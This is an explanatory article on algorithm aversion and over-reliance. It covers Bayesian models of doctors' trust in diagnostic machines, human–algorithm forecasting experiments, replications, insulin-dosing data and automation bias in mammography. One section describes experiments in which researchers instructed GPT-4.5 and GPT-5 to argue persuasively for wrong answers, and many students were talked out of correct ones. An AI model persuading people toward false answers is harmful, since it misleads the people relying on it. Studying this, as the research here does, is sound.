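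Suppose that 10 of 100 patients have a tumour. A better machine would flag 9 of those 10 and wrongly flag 9 of the 90 healthy patients. A worse machine would flag 7 patients with tumours and 27 healthy ones. If the doctor has the better machine and follows it, she performs 18 biopsies, and half of them find nothing. The machine also correctly clears 81 patients, but nobody checks them, so the doctor doesn't count them in its favour. Each tumour found multiplies the odds that she has the better machine by 9/7, and each needless biopsy divides them by 3. Her confidence that she has the better machine therefore falls, even though it is performing as it should.

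Once her confidence is low enough, she goes by her own judgment. She then performs biopsies on some healthy patients whom the machine had cleared, and these results restore her confidence in it. She starts following the machine again, and the needless biopsies lower her confidence once more. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the condition is rare enough (in this example, if fewer than about a third of patients have it). If the condition is more common, she eventually learns that the machine is better. But if the machine is worse than she is and the condition is common enough, she may become permanently convinced that the machine is better.

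In the model, a doctor who always follows her own judgment, but notes what the machine recommended for each patient she biopsies, finds out which machine she has. The periods when a doctor follows the machine are what prevent her from learning this, because she then checks only the patients it flags. Her repeated overruling, which may look like algorithm aversion, need not come from distrust of machines, as ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, pointed out in a press release.

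De Véricourt and Gurkan also consider a doctor who gives the machine's errors more weight than Bayes' rule allows. A little extra weight need not change the long-run outcome. In the example, she gives up on the better machine for good only if she weighs errors at least a little over twice as heavily as she should. Below that, she keeps wavering, as she would without the extra weight. With a worse machine, enough extra weight on errors protects her from trusting it by mistake.

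The doctor can escape the cycle by using the information in the cases she doesn't check. The better machine flags about 18 patients in 100 and the worse one about 34, so the number of flags alone would help her tell them apart. Learning every patient's true condition would also work. De Véricourt and Gurkan derived these results mathematically, not by observing doctors, and their model assumes that the doctor otherwise reasons perfectly and that the machine never changes. The model also can't explain the 2015 results, because those participants saw every outcome.

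Researchers who compare people with algorithms face the same gap, which they call the selective labels problem. It arises well beyond medicine. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes that a bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that the decision-maker may have acted on information missing from the records, so the unchecked cases may differ from the checked ones in ways that nobody can see afterwards. To find out whether its doctors have lost too much confidence in an algorithm, a hospital therefore has to follow up some of the patients they decided not to biopsy.

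## Why do people judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than a person's?

In Study 4 of the 2015 experiments, participants lost somewhat more confidence in the model than in another participant, even though the other participant made larger errors. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people are less tolerant of mistakes when an algorithm makes them, but their experiments provided little evidence about why. Earlier writers had suggested many reasons for avoiding algorithms, including that they are dehumanising and that they ignore whatever can't be put into numbers, but hardly anyone had tested these ideas.

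Here, judging a mistake harshly means losing confidence in whoever or whatever made it, which is different from assigning blame. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites studies in which people were more forgiving of a company when an algorithm rather than a person had caused the harm, and less outraged by discrimination when an algorithm was responsible. A radiologist might blame a program less than a colleague for missing a tumour and still be less willing to consult the program again.

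### People expect machines to be nearly perfect

Someone who expects occasional mistakes from people but near perfection from a machine will notice the machine's mistakes more. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several writers on the desire for perfect forecasts, including Einhorn, who titled a 1986 paper *Accepting error to make less error*. For example, a radiologist who would misread 25 scans in 100 on her own would make fewer errors with a program that misreads 20, but to use it she has to accept those 20 errors in advance.

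Researchers who study automation have a similar idea, the "perfect automation schema", which holds that operators believe an automated system performs perfectly, so they distrust it once they see it fail. The idea goes back to 2002 work by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues. In three experiments, they compared how much nearly 275 students relied on automated aids and on human ones while searching for targets in a visual detection task.

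Disappointed expectations can't fully explain why people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In Study 3b of the 2015 experiments, participants expected far too many exact forecasts from the model, but they also expected too many from themselves. Seeing how either one performed cut expectations of it by about half, yet people lost much less confidence in themselves than in the model.

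Participants in Study 3a did not say the model had disappointed them. They rated its performance against their expectations from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better), and the two groups that had watched it during practice gave average ratings of 2.99 and 3.11. However, people may not remember accurately what they had expected, and the effect in that study was small.

In Study 3b, seeing the model forecast also made some people less willing to use it, even though they still expected it to make more exact forecasts than they would. They can't have rejected the model because they thought they had a better chance of perfection, but they may have demanded near perfection from a machine and not from themselves.

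Dietvorst thinks people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether an algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. In one of his studies, described by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, participants stuck with human forecasts even though they believed an algorithm would outperform them. They had also learned that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal. Similarly, a radiologist who insists on 95% accuracy would reject a program that gets 80% of scans right and rely on her own judgment, which is right 75% of the time.

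### People think algorithms can't learn from their mistakes

A colleague who misses a tumour may be more careful next time, but a program with fixed rules will always give the same answer to the same scan. Participants in the 2015 experiments thought the human forecaster was better than the model at learning from mistakes, though worse at avoiding obvious ones. If people expect a person's errors to become rarer and an algorithm's to continue, they have a reason to take the algorithm's errors more seriously.

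Some experimental evidence supports this. Bad advice usually reduces reliance on an algorithm more than reliance on a person, but Longoni and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Berger and colleagues as showing an exception for an algorithm that could learn.

The explanation fits the 2015 bets less well. If people chose themselves because they expected to improve, practice should have made them more likely to choose themselves. But in Study 1, practice alone made almost no difference to the bets, and most participants who had only watched the model, without practicing, chose themselves. The paid rounds also gave participants no feedback, so they had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes after placing the bet.

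### People want a chance of a near-perfect answer

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) propose that people have diminishing sensitivity to error, so each extra unit of error bothers them less than the one before. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 seems larger than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12. This explanation doesn't require any special distrust of machines.

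This can make a worse forecaster more attractive. Suppose that an algorithm's forecasts are always off by 4, while a person's are exactly right half the time and off by 9 the other half. Suppose also that an error feels as bad as its square root, which is one simple way to represent diminishing sensitivity:

| | Errors | Average error | Average of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | always 4 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
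| Person | 0 or 9, equally often | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The person's forecasts are further off on average, but they seem more accurate because half of them are perfect and the bad ones don't seem as bad as they are.

Dietvorst and Bharti tested the idea in nine studies with 4,820 participants. Chicago Booth describes one in which people would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of being perfect than to models with the same average performance and expected earnings. In others, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. They chose their own more often when the task was less predictable, although unpredictability makes perfect forecasts rarer for everyone and so was no good reason to switch. Some chose their own forecasts despite knowing that the algorithm was better on average, because they thought they had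 a better chance of being exactly right.

In Study 3b of the 2015 experiments, however, people generally expected more exact forecasts from the model, so a preference for perfect forecasts should have led them to choose it. Seeing both forecasters reduced the model's expected lead from about 14 states to 7, which might explain why fewer people chose the model, but not why most people who saw both chose themselves.

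Diminishing sensitivity applies to errors by both people and machines. It can explain why someone prefers an erratic person to a consistent algorithm, but not why people lose more confidence in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake. It explains little about yes-or-no diagnoses, which can't be nearly right. It may matter more when a doctor estimates a quantity, such as how long a patient will live.

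Risking large errors for a better chance of a near-perfect forecast is sometimes sensible. In Study 1 of the 2015 experiments, participants were paid for a forecast only if it was within 5 percentiles of the truth, so missing by 60 percentiles was no worse for them than missing by 6. The same preference could do serious harm when choosing a drug dose, because one large error may be far more dangerous than several small ones.

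### People are harder on whichever option is not customary

In most experiments on algorithm aversion, the human is the usual decision-maker and the algorithm is new to the role. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) tried to separate the effect of being an algorithm from the effect of being new. They asked 1,199 online workers in the United States to judge mistakes in fictional cases.

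In Study 1 (594 people), some participants read that human officers customarily reviewed college applications, and others read that algorithms did. The customary option had done the job for ten years, 85% of the field used it, and the system depended on it. Participants then read about a test in which either a human or an algorithm searched 100 old applications for 30 students who had failed to graduate, and missed 16 of them. Study 2 (605 people) had the same design, but the human or algorithm searched 100 loudspeakers for 30 faulty ones and missed 12.

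Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how serious the mistake was and how concerned they were about continuing to use the person or algorithm that made it. Tariq and colleagues averaged the two ratings. Participants also recommended whether to use humans or algorithms in the future.

| | Human errs, humans customary | Algorithm errs, humans customary | Human errs, algorithms customary | Algorithm errs, algorithms customary |
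|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: severity | 4.23 | 5.01 | 4.60 | 4.91 |
| Study 1: still recommended | 55% | 11% | 18% | 19% |
| Study 2: severity | 4.68 | 5.36 | 4.93 | 5.16 |
| Study 2: still recommended | 48% | 6% | 7% | 31% |

In Study 1, people rated the algorithm's mistake 0.78 points more severely than the human's when humans were described as customary, and 0.31 points more severely when algorithms were. The gap shrank mainly because people rated the human's mistake 0.37 points more severely when algorithms were customary. They rated the algorithm's mistake only 0.10 points less severely.

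The two gaps give a rough idea of how much custom matters. Suppose people add one penalty for being an algorithm and another for being the newcomer. When humans are customary, the algorithm receives both penalties, which add up to 0.78. When algorithms are customary, the human receives the newcomer penalty, so the gap is the algorithm penalty minus the newcomer penalty, or 0.31. The algorithm penalty is then about 0.55 and the newcomer penalty about 0.24. In Study 2 they are about 0.46 and 0.23, so in both studies being an algorithm counted about twice as much against the decision-maker as being new.

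Custom had more influence on what people recommended. By the same calculation, its effect was about as large as the effect of being an algorithm in Study 1, and more than three times as large in Study 2. In Study 2, people clearly preferred an algorithm that erred to a human who erred if algorithms were customary.

Some of this may be good reasoning. Ten years of widespread use is evidence that a method works, so one bad test should lower confidence in it less than in a method with no record. Participants also had reason to worry about replacing something the whole system depended on. Tariq and colleagues varied all three features of custom together, so their studies can't show whether participants were protecting the familiar option or responding to what its history implied.

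Participants in these studies also judged described scenarios. None of them worked with the algorithm, watched it fail or had money at stake, and Tariq and colleagues did not preregister the studies. In Study 1 of the 2015 experiments, people did have money at stake, and most of those with no experience chose the model over themselves. Even if they thought of human judgment as the customary option, that didn't stop most of them from choosing the model before they had seen it err.

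### People generalise from one algorithm to others

Longoni and colleagues argue that when an algorithm makes a mistake, people conclude that other algorithms would make it too, because algorithms seem similar to them. People rarely draw the same conclusion about everyone in a job when one worker makes a mistake. The researchers call this generalizing from one algorithm to others "algorithmic transference" and report it in 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants.

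In one study, people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had been cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that another algorithm, or another person, would miscalculate benefits in Kentucky. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same (5.30 versus 4.78) in a similar study of people who worked or had trained in technology.

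People who scored higher on a 16-question quiz about AI were no less prone to the effect. But it largely disappeared when Longoni and colleagues told participants that different states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common. Participants who weren't told this rated the second algorithm's chance of error at 5.28 and the second person's at 4.39, while those who were told gave ratings of 4.64 and 4.45. Longoni and colleagues argue that if people simply disliked algorithms or held them to a higher standard, this information would not have narrowed the gap.

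However, the note nearly told participants what to answer, because it said the algorithms would be hard to put in one group. Participants also rated only the second algorithm, not the one that had failed. A higher standard could still explain why people lose confidence in a particular algorithm after seeing it err, as they did in the 2015 experiments.

Generalising can also be correct. If two hospitals run the same program, its flaws affect both, while two radiologists may have different weaknesses. But it is a mistake to assume that a program with different developers and data will fail in the same way.

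People may also generalise too far from an algorithm's performance on one task to the same algorithm's performance on others. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) describes experiments in which people assumed that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, and so concluded too much from an AI's failures on humanly easy tasks and its successes on humanly difficult ones. This would explain why a radiologist gives up on a program after it misses a tumour she can see plainly.

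### When would showing people failures backfire?

None of these experiments included failure training, in which people see or experience cases where the algorithm is wrong. The explanations lead to different predictions about whether such training would make clinicians reject good advice.

If inflated expectations are the problem, training that shows clinicians the program's mistakes should backfire mainly among those who expect it to be nearly perfect. Trainers could reduce the shock by giving the error rate first. But if clinicians hold the program to a standard it can't meet, they would also need to see how often they miss that standard themselves.

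People who believe that algorithms can't learn could abandon a program after it makes a mistake, because they expect it to keep making the same one. But the belief could also help them keep using the program. A radiologist who expects it to keep misreading scarred lungs knows to check those scans and can still use it for the rest.

Diminishing sensitivity predicts little backfire for yes-or-no diagnoses. For numerical estimates, it predicts that many small errors will put people off more than one large error of the same total size. Under the square-root rule, ten errors of 4 feel like a total of 20, while a single error of 40 feels like about 6. A trainer who shows people one large error might therefore do less damage than one who shows them many small ones.

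If people judge mistakes more harshly when they come from anything new, hospital staff who see a program make mistakes are most likely to lose trust in it when it is first introduced, which is also when they most need training. A training session that shows the program's mistakes should do less harm once the program has become routine.

Transference implies that clinicians who see one program fail may become warier of others in the same department, including more accurate ones, unless the trainer explains how the programs differ. This effect may be weaker where a clinician has the final say. In another study, Longoni and colleagues told people about an algorithm's failure and then asked how likely a second algorithm was to lead to a wrong decision. People rated the chance at 4.30 when the second algorithm would only assist a human decision-maker and 5.39 when it would decide alone, though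 they may have trusted the human to catch its mistakes.

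## Does the effect appear in replications, and does it last with repeated use?

Study 3b ended with people placing a single bet soon after they watched the model forecast. A radiologist who sees a program miss a tumour will probably get its next reading within minutes, and hundreds more after that. It matters to her whether other researchers can reproduce the 2015 result, and whether the loss of confidence lasts once the program gives good advice again.

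### The airline task again

Jung and Seiter repeated Study 3b in 2021 with participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the online labour market that Dietvorst and colleagues had used. They kept the airline task, the algorithm and the bonus scheme, but only two of the original four groups. The control group bet without any practice, while the model-and-human group bet after seeing both forecasters perform in ten practice rounds.

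Among the 438 participants in these two groups, 67% of those without practice bet on the algorithm, compared with 47% of those who had seen it perform. The equivalent figures in Study 3b were 54% and 42%. Betting on the algorithm was again worth more, at an average of 49 cents compared with 27 cents for participants' own forecasts.

Jung and Seiter suggest that aversion has grown since 2014, because the gap between the groups is wider than it was then. This evidence is weak, because with groups of this size, chance alone would make the two gaps differ by that much about one time in four. The increase in people's willingness to bet on an algorithm they had never seen is harder to explain by chance. Jung and Seiter argue that people with higher expectations have more confidence to lose when they see an ordinary algorithm at work.

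They also ran the comparison under three other conditions, each with its own pair of groups. Some participants received a fixed $2 and were told to do their best, some had only 12 seconds to decide, and some chose which four of five facts the algorithm would supposedly use. In all three pairs, people who had seen the algorithm perform were significantly less likely to bet on it. The effect therefore appeared in four comparisons, with a total of 1,840 people.

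Of the three changes, only time pressure seemed to weaken the effect. Almost 56% of people under time pressure bet on the algorithm after seeing it perform, compared with 47% in the plain replication. They had about as much confidence in the algorithm as other participants did, but less in themselves. However, Jung and Seiter used a one-sided test, and the result would have been borderline in a two-sided test.

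The main weakness of the replication is that many participants dropped out. Of 3,032 participants, 865 never answered the question about the bet, and Jung and Seiter excluded another 327 for other reasons. The practice groups had to make ten more forecasts, so more of their members may have dropped out. If the people who dropped out were the ones most willing to hand a tedious job to an algorithm, the results would overstate the full group's aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues excluded a similar share of their participants.

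*Replication report resources*, an undated set of teaching notes, describes this as the only published replication of the 2015 paper. That may be out of date, and at least one partial replication followed. In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) asked 288 people, mostly young and German, to imagine they were an executive predicting how well ten software engineers would do as consultants. The company would use the scores to decide whom to promote or, in another version, whom to dismiss. Participants could make the predictions themselves or leave all ten to an algorithm.

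About 30% of people who had not tried the algorithm let it make the predictions, compared with 15% of those who had seen it perform in ten practice rounds. The drop was larger for promotions (from 29% to 10%) than for dismissals (from 31% to 18%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Maasland and Weißmüller deliberately made the algorithm about as accurate as the participants, with an average error of 20.0 points compared with 20.7 for the participants, so people lost almost no accuracy by rejecting it. Their experiment supports the claim that seeing an algorithm perform makes people less willing to use it, but it can't show that people will give up a clearly better forecaster. Most participants also preferred their own predictions from the start, unlike those in the 2015 studies. Only half of the 574 people who began the experiment finished it.

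### One bad forecast among many

In *Understanding algorithm aversion*, Prahl and Van Swol (2017) looked at what happens when advice continues after a mistake. According to Process Online's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016), their participants forecast schedules for hospital operating rooms, an unfamiliar task. Some received advice from an advanced computer system and others from a person experienced in managing operating rooms. The advice was bad in the seventh of 14 trials.

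Prahl and Van Swol did not find that people generally used human advice more than the computer's over the whole experiment, but use of the computer's advice fell significantly more after bad advice. Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice while they forgive humans* reports that use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the human's fell by about 5%. These press figures are best taken as approximate. The design tests unequal forgiveness more directly than asking people to bet on either themselves or a model, because each participant had only one kind of adviser and both kinds failed at the same point.

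A later experiment did not find this unequal reaction. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (2023), asked people in the United Kingdom to imagine managing flood protection on a river. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a chart of recent water levels and predicted the next turning point, which determined how high they would stack sandbags. After seeing a forecast from either an algorithm or a human expert, they could revise their own. They then learned the true level and lost money for every centimetre they were off.

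The algorithm and the expert gave identical forecasts. The first-round forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting tokens, or about 60 pence of a possible £2 bonus. All the later advice was good. Leffrang and colleagues expected the algorithm to lose more influence than the expert after the error, then to recover faster.

The results supported only the second prediction. Between rounds one and two, the weight of advice changed by almost the same amount in both groups (the difference was 0.007). Between rounds two and ten, it rose by 0.28 more for the algorithm than for the expert, or by 0.32 more after adjusting for participants' initial expectations. Only the adjusted difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold, and only narrowly.

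The experiment was too small to rule out that people react differently to an error from an algorithm than to one from an expert. After exclusions, 42 people received advice from the algorithm and 45 from the expert. The data on the first two rounds are compatible with the weight given to advice falling by as much as 0.26 more for the algorithm than for the expert, which would be most of the average weight of 0.36. Leffrang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed a difference.

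Round one is also a poor baseline, because the forecast was already bad when people decided how much weight to give it. Some may have discounted it before learning that it was wrong. And every participant saw the error, so the later rise may not be a recovery from it. People might have come to use the algorithm more over ten rounds even if it had never failed.

Participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods next to each forecast. People who know an adviser has usually been close have good reason to treat one terrible forecast as a fluke. The 2015 participants didn't see this figure and could judge the model only by the practice rounds.

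### Early and late errors

The bad advice came halfway through one of these experiments and at the start of the other. Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much the timing should matter. In the earlier example, the radiologist's estimate of a program's accuracy fell from 90% to 82% when it misread the first scan she checked. If it had read six scans correctly and then misread the seventh, her estimate would have fallen from 94% to 88%. An early error lowers her estimate slightly more at the time, but her estimate at the end of the series is the same wherever the error came.

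The two experiments seem to show the reverse, with a marked extra fall for the computer after the mid-series error and no detectable one after the first-round error. People may be more disappointed in an adviser they have started to rely on. Leffrang and colleagues suggest that people also remember recent performance best, so an early error affects them less as good advice accumulates. But the contrast is weak evidence about timing, because neither experiment varied when the error came and the two used different tasks and advice.

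Some further evidence suggests that practice with feedback can increase the use of algorithms. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, a 2021 working paper, participants forecast the direction of a share price 40 times. According to a later summary in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*, the study found that people who work on similar paid tasks with regular feedback learn the limits of their own ability and use an algorithm more often. On this account, people use the algorithm more because they see more of their own mistakes.

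Experience can also have the opposite effect. In another share-price experiment, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2021) found that experienced participants relied less on an algorithm than inexperienced ones did, whether it forecast well or badly. When participants could freely adjust their final forecast, they relied about as much on a poor algorithm as on a good one. They gave the poor algorithm some weight even when they could have worked out that their own forecasts were better.

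### Generative AI that fails on some tasks

Two papers from 2026 examine how people respond to errors by generative AI. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants saw a summary of the results, including the percentage of errors, then bid to use the tool on new diagrams. If it succeeded, they earned 50 cents.

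The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids were similar whether the tool had failed on simple diagrams (23 cents) or complex ones (25 cents), but failures on simple diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more.

The bids fell by only 6 cents between the best and worst records, which doesn't look like an overreaction to additional errors. For someone indifferent to risk, the value of using the tool fell by about 20 cents, from 45 cents (a 90% chance of 50 cents) to 25 cents (a 50% chance). This comparison is rough because participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted they could do it well.

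The first error could still have lowered bids disproportionately. People who saw one failure in ten bid 18 cents less than the tool's record justified, and there was no comparison group that saw it succeed every time. The experiment also had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people would have forgiven a person more readily.

### Assistants that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested much worse advice. Students answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the student, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with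 the student.

The students in Experiment 1 learned the right answer after each conversation, and those in Experiment 2 did not. Experiment 3 assigned students at random to one condition or the other and left out the assistant that was right half the time. The table shows how many students the assistant persuaded in the fifth conversation, according to its record in the first four:

| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
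|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3, with feedback | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3, no feedback | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Students were easier to persuade in the first two experiments because the fifth question was one on which they had little confidence. In Experiment 3, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone the assistant persuaded switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

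Students who received feedback became less willing to follow assistants that made mistakes. In Experiment 1, an assistant that was always wrong won 56% of disagreements with them in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The share did not decline among students without feedback. In Experiment 2, students without feedback thought the assistant that was always right was wrong less often than the others (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but this made no difference to how many of them it persuaded in the fifth conversation.

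Even with feedback, many students still relied too much on an assistant that was always wrong. With only two possible answers, such an assistant is as informative as one that is always right, because a student who has spotted the pattern can choose the other answer. In Experiment 3, two-thirds of the students whose assistant had been right four times in a row then switched from a correct answer to the assistant's wrong one. Here, seeing the assistant fail protected students from over-reliance.

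Conversation contributed to this over-reliance. Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line message stating the assistant's answer, which is closer to what a diagnostic program gives a radiologist. When participants received feedback, messages that were always wrong persuaded 29% of those who disagreed with them in the first round, but only 4% in the fourth. In the final round, the messages persuaded 6%, compared with 21% for an assistant that could argue for its answer.

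Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions to persuade. All 263 people who received advice also received feedback. In the final round, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, respectively.

The adviser's record therefore mattered much more for the AI, which resembles the unequal reaction that Prahl and Van Swol found. But the AI had more influence to begin with, so even after the larger drop it was no less persuasive than a person with the same mixed record.

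Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor", and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, so the comparison is also not purely between a person and a machine. Jones and colleagues suggest that human advisers may have gained little from being right because they couldn't explain their answers convincingly. If so, the quality of the explanations, rather than beliefs about how machines err, may account for some of the difference.

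### Why the results differ

The clearest losses of confidence come from experiments that make people choose between the algorithm and themselves. *Not So Averse After All* describes this as the traditional way of measuring algorithm aversion. A small loss of confidence can reverse that choice, whereas in the flood task it would only have made someone move slightly less toward the advice. Forced choice can't fully explain the losses, because Prahl and Van Swol found a marked fall in confidence without it. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to make one binding choice or to take advice case by case, so we can only guess at the effect of that difference.

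Jung and Seiter's participants also made their bet straight after the practice rounds, before further experience with the algorithm could restore their confidence in it. In the flood experiment, nine good forecasts followed the bad one. The two results are compatible if people lose confidence quickly and regain it with further experience, but testing this would require asking people to bet again after more rounds.

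The type of error may matter too. The airline algorithm was usually off by a few places, so its mistakes looked typical of its performance, while the flood algorithm made one very large mistake among good forecasts. Leffrang and colleagues suggest that people may react differently to an error they can recognise as an outlier. The diagram experiment varied how many errors people saw and how hard the failed tasks were, but not how large the errors were. Only the number of errors clearly affected bids.

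Feedback is the difference with the best direct evidence, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned it in Experiment 3. An assistant's record affected how many students it persuaded in the final conversation only when the students had learned the right answers. A radiologist who rarely learns whether a program was right may therefore keep trusting a bad one. She may also miss the later successes that would restore her confidence in a good one.

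Showing people an algorithm's overall record might also soften their reaction to a single failure. Participants in the flood and diagram experiments saw such a summary, and neither experiment found a dramatic loss of confidence. But every participant saw one, so the experiments can't show how people would have reacted without it.

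## Do patients and clinicians turn away from medical algorithms that err?

The students who argued with GPT-4.5 could learn from its mistakes only if the researchers gave them the right answers. But someone with diabetes who takes too little insulin with lunch will see the result on her glucose meter within a few hours, and she will soon have to decide on another dose.

In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, Lin, Song-Hee Kim and Jordan Tong looked for algorithm aversion in 221,000 insulin dosing decisions. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake and more after they made one themselves, and the second change was larger. This pattern is the opposite of Dietvorst and colleagues' conclusion that people forgive their own errors more readily than an algorithm's. Tong's page at the Wisconsin School of Business lists the paper as accepted by *Management Science*.

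For example, suppose a patient takes the algorithm's recommended dose 60% of the time. If that rate falls by 3 percentage points after the algorithm makes a mistake and rises by 6 after she makes one, then after one mistake of each kind she will take the recommended dose 63% of the time.

Patients in the insulin study did react to the algorithm's mistakes, since they used it less afterwards. The direction of the difference also doesn't show how large it is. With so many decisions, even a difference too small to affect anyone's health could be statistically significant.

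### Whose mistake is a wrong dose?

Many people with diabetes use a bolus calculator, a program in an insulin pump or phone that recommends a dose for each meal. A typical one applies a fixed formula:

dose = (carbohydrate in the meal ÷ carbohydrate covered by one unit) + (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ (fall in glucose per unit) − insulin still active

Suppose a patient enters a meal of 60 grams of carbohydrate into an insulin calculator, and one unit of insulin covers 10 grams. Her glucose is 200 mg/dL, her target is 100, each unit lowers her glucose by 50, and she has one unit still active from an earlier dose. The calculator recommends 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. If she takes them and her glucose settles 100 above the target, she needed 9.

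The high reading shows that the dose was wrong, but not why. If the meal really contained 80 grams of carbohydrate, the patient miscounted and the calculator calculated correctly from the wrong number. If someone entered the wrong value for how long her insulin stays active, the calculator will keep making similar errors until she or her doctor changes the setting. A researcher who counts every bad reading after an accepted recommendation as the algorithm's mistake will include many of the patient's own. A patient who knows she miscounted has no reason to lose confidence in the calculator, so this method would make patients look more forgiving of the algorithm's errors than they are.

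Patients may also have good reason to learn more from their own mistakes than from the calculator's. Suppose the calculator recommends 7 units, but a patient takes 5 and ends up 100 above the target. She can tell from the reading that she should have taken the 7. If she takes the 7 with the same result, she learns that the recommendation was too low, but also that the 5 she had in mind would have been worse. The calculator's mistake supports her own judgment only if she would have changed the dose in the right direction. In the biopsy model of de Véricourt and Gurkan, by contrast, a doctor who overrules the machine and sends the patient home never finds out who was right.

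Another possible explanation is that any bad reading makes people use the calculator more, because they need to work out a correction. For example, if the algorithm's mistakes lowered use by 5 points and the patient's own mistakes raised it by 5, but the bad reading after either kind of mistake also raised use by 2, then use would fall by 3 points after the algorithm's mistakes and rise by 7 after the patient's own. Patients would seem more tolerant of the algorithm's mistakes even though they judged both kinds equally. To rule this out, a researcher would have to compare decisions that followed similar glucose readings.

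### Patients who gave up

Nobody randomly assigned these patients to use an algorithm, and the ones who react most strongly to its mistakes may drop out of the data. Suppose 100 patients each follow the algorithm 60% of the time. After a frightening mistake, 20 stop using it for good and the other 80 follow it 2 percentage points less often. Average use falls by nearly 14 points, but a researcher who studies only the patients who kept using it will see a fall of 2 points.

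It's hard to guess which way selection will distort a result like this, because the people who seek out an algorithm may not be the ones most open to its advice. In a trial of algorithmic advice on choosing health insurance, Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019, *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*) found that the people they predicted would respond most to the advice were less likely to ask for it.

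Lin and his co-authors also ran a controlled laboratory experiment, which makes selection a less likely explanation for the whole result. Feedback shifted people towards the human when they made a single decision, as in 2015, and towards the algorithm when they decided repeatedly, as in the insulin data. This is more direct evidence than the replications gave on whether it matters that people in the 2015 experiments had to commit themselves in one bet. Perhaps people are more willing to give an algorithm another chance when they can drop it after the next case.

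Lin concludes that feedback about performance does not fundamentally drive algorithm aversion, and may increase the use of algorithms when people interact with them repeatedly. The evidence supports the second claim better than the first, because the experiment also reproduced the old asymmetry in one-shot decisions. Medicine involves both kinds of decision. A radiologist can accept or reject a program's reading of each scan, while a hospital committee decides once, for thousands of scans, whether to renew the program's licence.

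### Clinicians who followed wrong advice

Patients who dose themselves see the effect on their own blood sugar. Clinicians judge other people's cases and often don't learn the results as quickly. In the best-known experiments on clinicians, many failed to catch the algorithm's errors.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12 cases, the least experienced radiologists were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%.

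This is evidence of over-reliance, and we can learn little from it about what radiologists do after they recognise an error. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion because it looks right to her has seen no reason to trust the system less. The most experienced radiologists caught more of the errors and so had more reason to become wary. To tell whether they did, we would need to know how they treated the correct suggestions that came after the first error they caught. If they started rejecting those too, that would be algorithm aversion, but accuracy on the 12 wrong suggestions doesn't measure this.

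In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews this experiment and newer ones. In an eye-tracking study, readers became much less accurate when the AI missed a cancer, which suggests that they made omission errors as well as commission errors. Sánchez treats these results as tentative because they come from single studies or simulated reading sessions.

The same review covers a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy worked through diagnostic cases with advice from a language model. The researchers had planted errors in some of the advice, and these misled the physicians despite their training. Van Zyl (2026) appears to describe the same trial in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, reporting that it was randomised and that the physicians showed significant automation bias even when the model was wrong. Since all of the physicians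 had the training, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. It does suggest that doctors may still follow a model's advice after a general course on AI. Courses built around an algorithm's failures may have a different effect.

### A tool for diagnosing autism

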